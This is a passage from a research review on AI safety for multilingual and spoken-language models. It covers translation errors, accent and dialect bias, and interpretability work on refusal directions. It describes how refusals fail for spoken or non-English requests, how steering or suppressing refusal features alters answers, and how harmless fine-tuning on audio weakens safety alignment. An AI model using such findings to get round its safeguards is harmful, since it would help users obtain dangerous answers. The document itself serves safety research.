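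The errors also have a different cause from most failures in RedVox. Telling someone to take antibiotics may be good advice, and it becomes dangerous only when the translation changes "antibiotics" to "insecticide". A model that refused every harmful request in Tigrinya could still make this error. Nigatu and colleagues found that rewording the English first, or translating through Arabic, removed some dangerous errors, but "antibiotics" still became "insecticide" with both methods.

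Their tests covered translation from English into the patient's language. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) illustrates errors in the other direction with sentences in Dinka, a language of South Sudan. Gemini translated a phrase about a person's history of diabetes as "What is the name you have been given in the *sugar*?" A voice service that translated a caller's words into English and its answer back again could make errors in both translations, even with perfect speech recognition. Neither study tested such a service.

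### Harm in deployed services

Most of the evidence comes from tests, anecdotes, related products or invented cases. It shows that certain failures can happen, but none of this work measures how often a deployed multilingual voice service harms its users.

Varuvel Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026) come closest to studying services in use. They examined eight AI deployments in seven countries and 18 languages, in fields such as health care, education, law and agriculture, using existing material and 17 interviews with developers and subject experts. They report what shaped the services, including language, safety and the intended users. Developers can explain their design choices, but they may never learn what a caller did with a bad answer.

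There are a few accounts of individual failures. At the launch of a research network for Asia, Africa and Latin America, speakers described an AI model that had translated "waters have broken" as "thrown away water," according to Digital Watch's summary of the event, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*. Such an error could be dangerous if a woman in labour were describing her symptoms. But the summary doesn't connect it to a particular patient or injury, so it is better evidence of a translation problem than of harm.

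The clearest accounts of people affected by AI systems come from content moderation. *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation covers fewer than 20* (Chamisa, 2026) describes Bereket Tsegay, who reviewed TikTok videos in Kenya. He spoke Amharic, but his queue included videos in Luo, Kikuyu, Dinka and many other languages. He usually left a video up if he saw nothing wrong in the pictures and nobody had complained, and he took it down if many people had complained.

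A Kenyan who posts about politics in Swahili lost his TikTok account in February 2025 and recovered it after an appeal. The loss harmed him, but he never learned the reason for it, so nobody can say whether the system had misunderstood his Swahili. TikTok removed more than 450,000 videos in Kenya in the first three months of that year, mostly by automated means, but the total doesn't show how many removals were mistakes. The company declined to tell reporters which African languages its tools cover.

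These cases are relevant because a moderation system, like a guardrail on a speech model, has to recognise harmful content in the language that someone uses. They also show that such systems can both remove harmless videos and leave harmful ones up. But TikTok's systems decide what other people can see rather than answering callers' questions, so their errors don't show how often voice services fail.

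Other cases are hypothetical. Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, imagines a Somali-language service that follows up patients after surgery and performs well on average but misses a warning sign. Hussein proposes that clinicians decide in advance which failures are unacceptable, and that a good average score should never make up for one of them. The idea is attractive because a word error rate treats every word alike, while a patient's safety may depend on whether the service catches the word for "bleeding." Hussein presents the framework as untested.

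In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) suggests why ordinary safety tests may miss such problems. She separates the risks of a model's abilities, such as deception or help with biological weapons, from those that arise when an institution uses the model. One of her examples is a medical translation system that fails in a language nobody had tested. The same wrong answer could do much more damage where the caller has nobody else to ask than where a nurse checks it, and a benchmark like RedVox can't measure that difference.

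Complaints would also be a poor measure of harm. A caller who is told "insecticide" instead of "antibiotics" may notice that something is wrong, but probably won't notice a wrong dose. To estimate a harm rate, a service would need fluent speakers to review a random sample of calls, clinicians to judge the advice, and some way to find out what the callers did next.

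## Accents and dialects within one language

"Accent bias" can refer to several ways a speaker's accent changes a model's answer. Suppose a Nigerian woman asks a speech model, in English, whether she can take more paracetamol than the leaflet says. The model might transcribe her words incorrectly and answer a different question. It might transcribe every word correctly but treat her as less educated than an American who said the same thing. Or it might make neither mistake but still be more or less likely to discourage the overdose than if the American had asked.

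### Mishearing

Speech recognisers have long made more errors with some speakers than with others. Stanford News' *Automated speech recognition less accurate for blacks* (2020) describes a test of programs from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on more than 2,000 samples from recorded interviews. On average, the programs got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The error rate was still almost twice as high for Black speakers when the researchers compared people of the same age and gender saying the same words, so vocabulary can't have been the main cause.

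*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2026) also found that errors in the commercial systems it examined varied with how people pronounced certain vowels, for instance whether "cot" and "caught" sounded the same. The effect was strongest for African American speakers.

Differences in grammar can also cause errors. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) cites research in which recognisers failed on the habitual "be" of African American English, as in "she be taking two". If a transcript changed that to "she'd be taking two", a dose she takes regularly would read as hypothetical.

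Newer speech models still struggle with African speech. *AfriVox* (Awobade, Sanni and colleagues, 2026) compared them with conventional recognition and translation systems on 20 African languages, African-accented French and more than 100 African accents of English. Performance varied substantially even among languages the models are supposed to support. Unscripted speech was a particular concern, which matters here because most spoken safety tests use prepared sentences. Further training cut Qwen2.5-Omni's word error rate by up to 54% in three Nigerian languages, so a shortage of training data probably explains much of the weakness, though that result concerns languages rather than accents of English.

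Recognition errors carry over into a system's later steps. *NaijaS2ST* (2026) compared translations of British-accented and Nigerian-accented English speech into Nigerian languages. The strongest cascaded systems generally did better with the British speakers. Only four people recorded the British test set, so their individual voices may account for part of the difference.

How much a caller's accent matters also depends on the model. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) simulated customer service calls to a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. A program with a synthetic voice played the customer, and a voice agent had to complete tasks such as exchanging an order or changing a flight. The agent succeeded only if it left the company's records in the correct state. Agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI completed between 31% and 51% of the tasks when the customer had an American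 accent and the audio was clean.

The team then added background noise, interruptions and other accents, separately and together. Accents reduced performance the most. xAI's agent lost 38% of its clean-audio performance, while Google's was nearly unaffected. The 38% may come from the retail calls alone, because all the difficulties combined, including accents, reduced xAI's successes by only about a quarter across the three kinds of company. Retail calls depend heavily on names, email addresses and order numbers, where one wrong character can stop the agent from finding the account. Each simulated customer also had a particular voice and speaking style, so accent may not explain the whole loss.

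xAI's agent completed slightly more tasks than the others, both with clean audio and under realistic conditions. A company that chose an agent by its average score would therefore have picked the one that accents affected most.

Accents seem to matter much less in multiple-choice questions. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026) had synthetic voices read questions from a general knowledge test in three languages, with two or three accents per language. The table shows the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged over a male and a female voice and two orders of the answer options.

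| Language and accent | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| English, American | 80.1% |
| English, British | 79.4% |
| English, Indian | 79.5% |
| Chinese, Beijing | 63.8% |
| Chinese, Northeastern | 62.1% |
| Korean, Seoul | 62.7% |
| Korean, Jeolla | 61.1% |

The English accents differ by less than one percentage point, while English is more than 15 points ahead of the other languages. Some individual comparisons show larger gaps. With the female voice and the options reversed, accuracy was 64.0% for the Beijing accent and 57.8% for the Northeastern one. But reversing the options could change accuracy by nearly seven points with the same accent. Across all nine models in the study, answers stayed fairly consistent when the accent changed.

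The recordings were easy to understand, however. Google's text-to-speech program produced them, and when the team checked them with two speech recognisers, at least one made no errors on 91% of the English recordings. A real Indian speaker on a poor phone line could be much harder to understand. The models also only had to choose between four options, so they could miss a word or two and still answer correctly, whereas an agent writing down an email address has to get every character right.

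### What speakers report

Being repeatedly misheard affects people in ways that error rates don't measure. Liang and Wassink surveyed 215 people in Atlanta, the Gulf Coast, Miami Beach and Tucson who regularly use voice technology and speak dialects that are under-represented in its training data. Most felt that the technology failed to consider their cultural background and said they had to adjust constantly to make it work. They pronounced words with exaggerated care or switched to a more standard variety of English. Many recognised that developers hadn't built the systems for people like them, but still took the failures as a sign of their own inadequacy. Participants were still very willing to help improve the technology.

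The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how much more often these speakers have trouble than other Americans do. Some samples were also unusual. The Atlanta group included people recruited at a conference of Black engineers, and the Miami Beach group came from a university. The answers date from July 2023 to August 2025, so many of the complaints probably concern older systems.

The adjustments people described also complicate safety testing. If someone hides her dialect when talking to a machine, recordings of her ordinary conversation may be harder for a model to process than her actual calls. But she may be unable to hide it when she is frightened or in pain, so the service could work worst when she urgently needs help.

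Mint's *Landmark study helps AI better understand accents and dialects* cites a survey in which 52% of UK residents were concerned that AI might struggle with accents or dialects, including 67% in Northern Ireland and 71% in Scotland. The article announces a research project with ICS.AI, which provides AI for public services, and doesn't explain who ran the survey or how. The figures also measure concern, which people may feel even if they have never had a call go wrong.

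### Judging the speaker

Models can also use an accent as information. *MMA-ASIA* (2025) tested models on knowledge of Asian cultures, using synthetic voices with standard English and several national accents. On questions about the matching culture, Qwen's accuracy rose by 3.6% with a Japanese accent and 2.8% with an Indonesian one. The paper attributes this to training data in which accented English often occurs alongside facts about the speaker's country, so the accent serves as a hint. The gains are small and the explanation is unproven, but a model that uses accents this way might also use them to make assumptions about the speaker.

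A University of Washington study found that AI models give lower scores to speakers with some English accents. The researchers asked four models to rate people's content and delivery in job interviews, conference presentations and tests of spoken English, using a seven-point scale. Qazinform's *AI models rank English accents differently, raising fairness concerns* reports that the speakers said identical things in different accents. Speakers with American and British accents scored highest, those with Indian accents came in the middle, and those with Chinese and Nigerian accents generally scored lowest.

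Mishearing doesn't explain these differences, because the models could transcribe the accented speech accurately. Yet their written explanations described some Chinese and Nigerian speakers as hard to understand. The researchers suggest that the training data may portray people with these accents that way. Training that rewards conventional ideas of professional speech could have the same effect.

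The researchers repeated the test with recordings of 52 people from the five countries and found even larger differences than with the artificial voices. This is evidence that synthetic speech doesn't always exaggerate the effects of accent, but it doesn't prove that real accents have a stronger effect. The recordings also differ in pace, hesitation and microphone quality, and with roughly ten speakers per country, these differences might not average out.

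Qazinform doesn't report the size of the differences or separate results for content and delivery. An examiner of spoken English can reasonably consider how easy a speaker is to follow, so a lower delivery score might sometimes be defensible. But someone who gives the same interview answer as an American shouldn't get a lower score for content.

Employers already use software for similar work. Allison Koenecke, who led the Stanford study of speech recognisers, says in Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) that many Fortune 100 companies use HireVue, which transcribes and scores recorded interviews. HireVue says its assessments help ensure that employers evaluate candidates only on job-related grounds. The Washington researchers tested general-purpose models, so their results don't show how HireVue's tool treats accents.

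*VIBE* (2026) used recorded voices to measure how much models' answers change with a speaker's accent. In one test with 24 speakers, the average bias score was 8.25 when models gave advice but only 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates. DeSTA was the most sensitive model on four of the five tasks. A second set of recordings, in which speakers had other first languages and read different sentences, produced a similar ranking of the models (a correlation of 0.76, where 1 would mean identical rankings). Sensitivity to accent therefore seems to be a fairly stable property of a model.

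*VIBE*'s score measures how much answers shift between groups of speakers, whether or not the shift is for the worse. This may explain why its low score for candidate reviews seems at odds with the Washington results on job interviews. The Washington models also had to rate delivery, which made accent more likely to affect their ratings. For someone asking a voice service about her medicine, *VIBE*'s result for advice is more worrying.

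A model may react to an accent without being able to identify it. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) tested three models on cloned voices with six accents. When asked to identify the accent, the models answered "mainstream US English" 95% of the time, and none correctly identified a Chinese, Eastern European or Latin American accent. The most accurate model, Qwen3-Omni, which was also in the Washington study, was right 25.0% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance. It identified the speaker's gender correctly 98.3% of the time.

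Qwen3-Omni may respond to features of an accent that it has no label for. Alternatively, the cloned voices may have lost much of their accent, which would also help explain why Qwen3-Omni and another model, OmniVinci, transcribed all six about equally well. In either case, asking a model where a speaker comes from is a poor test of whether it will treat her fairly.

Written dialect can also affect a model's judgements. UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds* describes research in which language models assigned speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs and convicted them of crimes more often. When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, the models used words like "brilliant" and "intelligent". Developers had apparently removed much of the models' open prejudice without removing their associations with the dialect.

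German researchers found something similar, according to the broadcaster DW. They gave models texts in standard German or one of seven dialects, including Bavarian and Kölsch, the dialect of Cologne. In nearly all the tests, the models stereotyped the dialect speakers, describing them as uneducated or in need of anger management. The bias grew when the researchers told the models that a text was in dialect. In the American study, by contrast, the models praised the group when it was named openly. The difference may be that developers have worked hard to stop models from insulting African Americans but have given little thought to speakers of German dialects.

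### Refusing differently

These judgements could plausibly make refusals more or less common. A model that associates an accent with crime might refuse more harmless requests from people who have it, or it might give them worse advice without refusing anything. A low interview score doesn't necessarily lead to either effect, so researchers need to test refusals directly.

The direct evidence conflicts. Savoldi and colleagues note that Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025) reported strong accent effects with synthetic voices. But when Savoldi and colleagues tested models on RedVox, their own recordings of real people, they found that bias against non-native English speakers was negligible or not statistically significant in five of eight models.

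They also report that the bias was statistically significant in six of the eight models, though a statistically significant difference can still be too small to matter. The effect was negligible in three of the six, small for Gemma 4 and Voxtral, and medium for GPT-realtime-2.

The measure behind these descriptions compares random pairs of answers, one given to a non-native speaker and one to a native speaker:

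r = P(the non-native speaker's answer is worse) − P(the native speaker's answer is worse)

If both groups got equally good answers, r would be zero. The negligible effects were below 0.1. For GPT-realtime-2, r was 0.346, so in 100 random pairs of one native and one non-native speaker, the non-native speaker would get the worse answer about 35 more times than the native speaker.

The team ranked answers from best to worst as safe, safe by accident, controversial and unsafe, so a harmless reply to a misunderstood request counted as worse than an answer that recognised the harm. GPT-realtime-2 gave non-native speakers more of these accidentally safe answers, which suggests that it had trouble understanding them. Its large effect is mostly due to mishearing and provides little evidence that it was more likely to help non-native speakers do something dangerous.

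Even with the unreleased recordings included, the comparison covered 13 non-native speakers and only five native ones, so one bad microphone could have affected a fifth of the native speakers' recordings. The volunteers also recorded different batches of requests, and one group may have had harder ones. The significance tests seem to treat each answer as independent, although each person contributed many, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

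The team also looked only for worse outcomes among non-native speakers. If a model refused harmful requests from non-native speakers more often, this test would not have counted the difference as bias. Because the test included no harmless requests, it also couldn't detect differences in over-refusal.

The non-native speakers were all proficient in English and worked at European institutions, so the results provide little evidence about people with less fluent English or about many accents common elsewhere. "Native" is also a poor proxy for accent, since it includes speakers from both Glasgow and Texas.

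### Why the results may disagree

One possible explanation is that synthetic accents are often unconvincing. In *It's not a representation of me* (2025), listeners were asked to identify the accents of artificial voices labelled with their own accent. They agreed with 98% of Speechify's American labels and 90% of its British ones. For ElevenLabs, another provider, they agreed with all the American labels but only 12% of the Indian and 10% of the African ones. If Indian listeners don't recognise a voice as Indian, a model's response to it is weak evidence of how the model treats people from India.

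Text-to-speech programs can also distort the words themselves. *RVCBench* (2026) tested voice-cloning programs on 12 English accents. With one program, Higgs, the word error rate was 44% for the Indian accent and 19% for the American one, though the Indian figure had a wide margin of error. With Higgs TTS 3, both rates were 1%, but its Indian clones resembled the original speakers less, with a similarity score of 0.35 compared with 0.51 for Higgs. A researcher may therefore have to choose between clearer words and a closer match to the speaker's voice.

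Such distortion, like the hesitations of real speakers, could make harmful answers more or less common. If researchers also add noise or echo, they can't attribute the result to accent unless they test each change separately, as Ray and colleagues tried to do in their customer service calls.

If human reviewers discard synthetic recordings that sound unnatural, they could remove the strongest accents. In *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026), listeners rated Japanese-accented English as less natural than American English. Native English speakers marked down strong accents more than Japanese listeners did, even when asked to judge how human the speech sounded.

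The conflict may also have less to do with synthetic speech than with differences in the models and test format. RedVox includes models released after Roh and colleagues published their results, and the customer service calls show that models can respond very differently to the same accents. RedVox's format could also have reduced the effect, because a model that misheard the spoken half of a request could still read the typed half.

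Human speakers produced larger differences in the Washington study, which makes it hard to attribute the whole conflict to artificial voices. But rating someone's delivery is very different from responding to a request for a gun, so the result doesn't show that human accents have a large effect on refusals. Differences between the models and the tests seem at least as likely to explain the conflict as synthetic speech. For most of the models in RedVox, the evidence suggests at most a small disadvantage for proficient non-native speakers, but it doesn't rule out larger effects for other accents.

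### Dialect wording and refusals

Dialect could affect refusals even when requests are typed. In Scots, the paracetamol question might be "Can ah tak mair paracetamol than the leaflet says?" As with the Italian version, a model could understand the question and still not give the warning. Singlish differs enough from standard English that researchers have tried safety training designed for it.

The American and German studies also make the opposite error plausible. If a model associates dialect with crime or anger, it might infer harmful intent from an ordinary question. But both studies measured how models judge people, and a model that stereotypes dialect speakers does not necessarily refuse more of their requests. To detect both errors, researchers would have to give models harmful and harmless requests in the dialect, along with standard versions that have the same meaning. Native speakers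 would need to check the wording, because a clumsy imitation of Scots could confuse a model in ways that genuine Scots would not.

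## Evidence from inside the models

A model's answers don't show where inside the model a refusal failed. The harmless controls that Ceccatelli and colleagues used suggest that misunderstanding isn't the only cause of unsafe answers, but they can't locate the other causes. With an open model, researchers can record the activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, and look for the point where the activations for English and Italian, or for text and speech, start to differ.

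There is good reason to expect safety training in written English to carry over to other languages and to speech. A model trained on both English and Italian can use the same concept of poison for both. If "poison" and "*veleno*" produce similar activations by the middle layers, then training the later layers to refuse English requests about poison should also affect how the model responds to Italian ones. The same applies to speech if the encoder and projector turn a spoken word into a representation close to that of the typed word.

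Training adjusts a model using only the examples in the training data. Activations for spoken Italian could be close enough to those for typed English for the model to interpret the request correctly, yet too different to trigger a refusal.

### The refusal direction

To look for whatever triggers a refusal, researchers run many harmful and harmless requests through a model, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. They call the result the refusal direction:

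r = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

score of a new request = h · r / ‖r‖

Here h is the activation for the new request and ‖r‖ is the length of r. The score, or projection, measures how far h lies along the direction. Researchers usually calculate a direction at every layer and keep the one that best separates the two groups (*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, 2026).

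Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two. Suppose the harmful average is (3, 2) and the harmless average is (0, −2). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by the length gives (0.6, 0.8). The question about exceeding the paracetamol dose, typed in English, produces the activation (2, 1), which scores 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. The same question in spoken Italian produces (1.5, 0), which scores 0.9. If the model refuses only at scores of 1.0 or more, it discourages the overdose in English but helps with it in Italian. Yet the Italian question scores far above the harmless average of −1.6, so the activation still reflects most of what makes the question risky.

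This picture is simplified, because real models have no single cut-off. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities.

The direction can also mix harm with refusal, since harmful and harmless requests differ in their content and in the answers they usually get. *ALTSTEER* (2026) reduces this problem by comparing harmful requests that a model refused with harmful requests that it fulfilled.

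Even a clean direction provides only a correlation, because a low score along it and a harmful answer might both result from a misheard word. To test for a cause, researchers have to change something inside the model while keeping the request the same, and check whether the answer changes.

In speech models, Foo and Lee found that changes along a direction inside the language model affected how strongly it leaned towards opening with a refusal, while the changes they tried in the projector did not. This fits the idea that speech models inherit their refusals from a text model, though it doesn't rule out more complicated mechanisms in the audio components. Foo and Lee describe the direction as linked to refusal, not as a pure measure of harm. They also warn that the first token doesn't determine the rest of the answer.

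### Whether models decide in English

If a model converts everything into English-like concepts before it responds, safety training in English should work in every language it understands. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) looked for this conversion in four open text models using the logit lens. This method applies a model's final word-choosing step to activations in earlier layers, which gives a rough estimate of the word the model would produce if it stopped there.

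When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in its middle layers before the French ones. Small grammatical words such as "*le*" and "*du*" didn't appear in English first. In a repeat of the test on 720 generated sentences per model, 71% of Mandarin words passed through English in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama and 41% in Aya, which its developers trained on 23 languages.

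The logit lens may exaggerate the role of English. It converts every activation into a token, so it could show the nearest English word for a concept that belongs to no particular language. Some words, such as "water", are also spelled the same in English and Dutch.

Schut and colleagues pushed the models' activations towards a topic, such as animals, while the models wrote in a language other than English. The pushes worked better when the researchers calculated them from English sentences than from sentences in the output language. This is evidence that the English-derived part of the activations helps cause the output, because changing it changed the output. It doesn't prove that the models think in English, since English pushes might work better simply because the models learned English concepts more precisely.

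None of these tests involved refusals. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested whether a refusal direction calculated from English requests also controls refusals in other languages, then repeated the test with directions from three other languages. The directions carried over to other languages.

The finding covers only "safety-aligned" languages, meaning those in which a model already refuses most harmful requests. It shows that refusal works in much the same way across these languages. A model could use the same refusal direction for English and Swahili and still give most harmful Swahili requests too low a score on it to refuse them. The later paper on low-resource languages adds that what deserves a refusal can vary with culture and law, which a direction based on translated English requests might miss.

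A shared mechanism also can't explain every difference between languages. Zhang and colleagues found some models least safe in English, which would be odd if models simply learned to refuse in English and that behavior transferred only partly to other languages.

### Safety features in eight languages

Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B in finer detail. They asked the models questions about harmful uses of technology in English, Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi. They then examined each layer with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features.

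The researchers identified three kinds of features. Harm features were active when the model went on to give a harmful answer, harmless features when it went on to give a safe one, and language features when the prompt was in a particular language. They kept the five strongest features of each kind for each layer and language.

The early layers contained almost no information about whether an answer would be harmful. The signals were strongest in the late layers for nearly every language. English was an exception in Llama, where its harm signal peaked at layer 19 of 32, compared with layers 26 to 31 for the other seven languages.

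In Llama and Gemma, languages shared their safety features most in the middle layers, so a refusal might depend on activations that have already begun to separate by language. In Qwen, they shared the most near the end. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, Qwen's harmless features for Indonesian and Vietnamese reached a similarity of 0.75 in the late layers. English was the most isolated language in all three models, and its similarity to any other language never exceeded 0.25 in those layers.

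This result and the finding that an English refusal direction works in other languages can both be true, though they seem to conflict. A refusal direction averages everything that differs between two groups of requests, while Upadhyaya and Sikdar compared only five features per language, which they acknowledge is a coarse approximation. Two languages could have different top features and still share many weaker ones.

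In the late layers of Llama and Qwen, harm features also overlapped with language features, with average similarities of 0.30 and 0.34, against around 0.1 in Gemma. To test whether this overlap matters, Upadhyaya and Sikdar suppressed the five harm features while the models answered Hindi questions. All three models gave fewer harmful answers. But Llama and Qwen also drifted out of Hindi, and only 76% and 79% of their answers were fully fluent, compared with 95% for Gemma.

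They conclude that the overlap predicts how much a safety intervention will disrupt the language of the answer. The evidence broadly supports this, since Gemma had by far the least overlap and the least disruption. The evidence for the order of the other two models is weaker, because Qwen had slightly more overlap than Llama in the Hindi test but was slightly more fluent. In another test, which replaced Vietnamese safety features with Chinese ones, the three models fell in the predicted order. The share of lines in Vietnamese dropped by 61 percentage points in Qwen, five in Gemma and less than one in Llama. With only three models, though, the right order would come up by chance one time in six.

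These interventions show that the features influence answers, but not that overlap with language causes safety gaps. The paper notes that the overlap varies independently of how safely the models perform. The paper is also inconsistent about which features depend more on language. Its closing discussion identifies the harmless features as more language-dependent in Llama and Qwen, but its results mostly point to the harm features.

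### Typed and spoken versions of the same question

For speech, researchers compare a model's activations for a typed question with those for a recording of it. In *Understanding the Modality Gap*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) turned four text models into speech models and tracked the activations during training. They added a sound encoder and a small projector to each model, then trained on about 637,000 synthetic English dialogues. They trained each model twice, once by adjusting all the language model's weights and once with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them.

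In deeper layers, the typed and spoken activations pointed in increasingly similar directions but also moved further apart, like the tips of two arrows that keep growing at a narrow angle. The refusal score depends on an activation's length as well as its angle, so in the invented example, halving the length of the typed English activation would halve its score from 2.0 to 1.0.

Similarity of direction accounted for about 75% of the variation in the modality gap across the LoRA versions, and 39% across the fully trained versions. However, these figures come from comparing the same models at different stages of training, and longer training could improve both similarity and spoken performance without one causing the other.

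Xiang and colleagues turned the activations for spoken input towards those for typed input. This improved accuracy on factual questions in five of eight settings, left it unchanged in one and reduced it in two. Matching the lengths of the activation vectors helped in only one of the eight. Before one answer was corrected, the model had confused "Brittany" with "Britain" and replied that people there speak English. The difference in direction therefore seems to contribute to the gap, but not consistently.

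One of the team's tests was AdvBench, the written set of harmful requests, so their results also show when the models began refusing spoken requests. The table covers the LoRA versions.

| Text model | Spoken requests refused, early in training | Spoken, end of training | Typed, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 32.2% | 84.4% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.1% | 96.9% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2% | 79.7% | 97.7% |
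| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.0% | 96.9% | 99.4% |

The team had filtered the dialogues for safety, so the speech training probably contained few harmful requests. Most of the refusals must have come from the text models and carried over to speech as speech and text grew more alike inside the models. When the team trained all the weights, every model ended up refusing more than 98% of harmful spoken requests.

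Refusal may carry over from text to speech more easily than reasoning. At the end of LoRA training, Llama 3.2 3B got 23% of spoken multiple-choice science questions right, no better than guessing among four options, compared with 77% of typed ones. Yet it refused four fifths of the spoken harmful requests. It also answered 40% of spoken factual questions correctly, compared with 52% of typed ones, so it wasn't refusing everything. The benchmark scores refusals without a judge model, so the refusal rates early in training may be low partly because confused but harmless answers counted as failures to refuse. All the speech was synthetic and in English, the language in which inherited refusals have the best chance of working.

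A model can have similar activations in its middle layers for typed and spoken versions of a question and still answer them differently. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (Hsu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared typed and spoken reasoning questions in four open speech models. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-Omni answered 72.7% correctly when they were typed and 59.9% when they were spoken. Most of the difference came from puzzles about who is lying, where accuracy in a separate run was 89.6% for typed questions and 52.0% for spoken ones.

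In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, activations for typed and spoken questions became very similar in the middle layers, but the late layers then favoured the correct answer to different degrees. Qwen2.5-Omni answered 233 questions correctly only when they were typed and 107 only when they were spoken. In both groups, the correct answer had a larger lead in the form the model got right. This is close to true by definition, because the questions were grouped by which form the model got right, but it does show that the difference between the forms emerges near the end of the model.

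Dissimilar activations don't guarantee different scores either. Qwen2-Audio's activations for speech and text were only weakly similar, yet its speech and text scores differed by just 2.2 percentage points on this set, compared with 43 on a general knowledge test.

Hsu and colleagues also tested a possible cause in Qwen2.5-Omni. When the model prepares an answer, it spreads its attention, the weight it gives to each part of the input, much more widely over speech than over text. When the team narrowed the attention in the late layers without changing the recording, the model leaned more strongly towards one of two possible answers, whether or not that answer was correct. The experiment therefore shows that attention affects how decisively this model chooses between answers, but not that it affects whether the model chooses correctly.

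These were reasoning tests, and the results may not hold for refusals. If they do, a model's middle layers could represent a spoken Italian request much like its typed English version, and the model could still give a harmful answer.

### When text and speech disagree

Voice services often give a model a recording along with text such as instructions, earlier messages or a patient's record. Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, tested which source models follow when the two conflict. Each of 57,602 items paired a recording of a real speaker with a transcript containing one wrong detail, such as "five cats" instead of "three cats". The prompt included a warning that the transcript might be incorrect and an instruction to answer from the recording. The table shows how often the models followed the transcript anyway.

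| Language | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | Ultravox | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.1% | 11.3% | 39.2% | 69.2% |
| German | 11.3% | 13.6% | 48.5% | 63.6% |
| French | 12.6% | 19.8% | 47.7% | 71.0% |
| Italian | 8.9% | 21.4% | 40.1% | 70.4% |
| Portuguese | 10.3% | 21.9% | 49.4% | 71.5% |
| Arabic | 19.9% | 25.1% | 53.8% | 50.4% |
| Japanese | 30.2% | 30.2% | 55.1% | 51.8% |
| Chinese | 31.8% | 42.8% | 57.6% | 56.2% |

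When a recording and a text conflicted, Gemini followed the wrong text about four times as often in Chinese as in English. Failure to recognize the speech can't be the main reason for its errors, because it answered 97.2% of the questions correctly from the recordings alone. When Billa replaced each recording with an accurate transcript, Gemini followed the wrong text only 1.6% of the time, compared with 16.6% with the recordings. For GPT-4o the figures were 0.9% and 23.2%. Both models could follow the more reliable source but did so less often when it was speech.

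Qwen2-Audio appears to reverse the pattern, with less preference for text in Arabic, Japanese and Chinese, but it may have been guessing. There were only two possible answers, so a model that understood neither source would follow the text about half the time, and Qwen2-Audio's rates in those languages are close to 50%.

Billa also trained parts of Ultravox separately on conflicting examples. Training only the projector increased the model's preference for text, while training only the language model reduced it. As in Foo and Lee's tests of refusal, the language model mattered rather than the components that handle sound.

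This wasn't a safety test, and the two best models in it are no longer current. But the same preference could be dangerous on a health line. If a caller says she took ten tablets but her record lists two, a model that relies on the record will reassure her.

### Harmless training that weakened refusals

*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* provides the most direct test of how training on speech or text affects refusals in the other form. It examines what happens when a well-meaning developer trains a speech model further on harmless questions. For this comparison, the team used the quarter of its 6,083 spoken factual questions that were closest in meaning to a set of harmful requests. They trained one copy of each model on the recordings and another on the transcripts. They updated only the language model, using LoRA, and kept the sound encoder fixed.

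They then played 520 harmful requests from AdvBench to each version in a single synthetic voice, and a classifier labelled the answers.

| Harmful compliance rate | Before | After training on recordings | After training on transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 20.2% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 9.4% | 16.4% |

Training on recordings of the questions made Audio Flamingo 3 less safe, while training on transcripts of the same questions made it safer. Both kinds of training made Qwen2.5-Omni less safe, but the transcripts had the larger effect. The percentages depend heavily on the amount of data. With three quarters of the recordings instead of one quarter, Audio Flamingo 3's figure rose to 32.1% and Qwen2.5-Omni's to only 2.7%. The comparison excludes the study's third model, Kimi-Audio, because its public training program requires audio.

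The team attributes the difference to how each model connects sound to language. Audio Flamingo 3 passes the encoder's output through a two-layer projector that compresses it. The team argues that this puts speech in a region of the language model's activations far from text, where the refusals inherited from written training are weakest. Training on recordings then teaches the model to answer helpfully in that region without reinforcing refusal. Training on transcripts happens in the region where the model originally learned to refuse, and leaves its refusals intact.

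Qwen2.5-Omni passes on its encoder's output almost unchanged, so its internal representations of speech and text overlap. Training on either speech or text therefore disrupts the same refusals, and training on text disrupts them more because it acts on them directly.

The activations support this account well for Audio Flamingo 3. The team calculated a refusal direction by comparing harmful requests that the original model refused with those it fulfilled. At layer 26 of 28, the average score along this direction fell from about 186 to 34 after training on recordings but stayed near its original level after training on transcripts, and the model's answers changed along with the scores.

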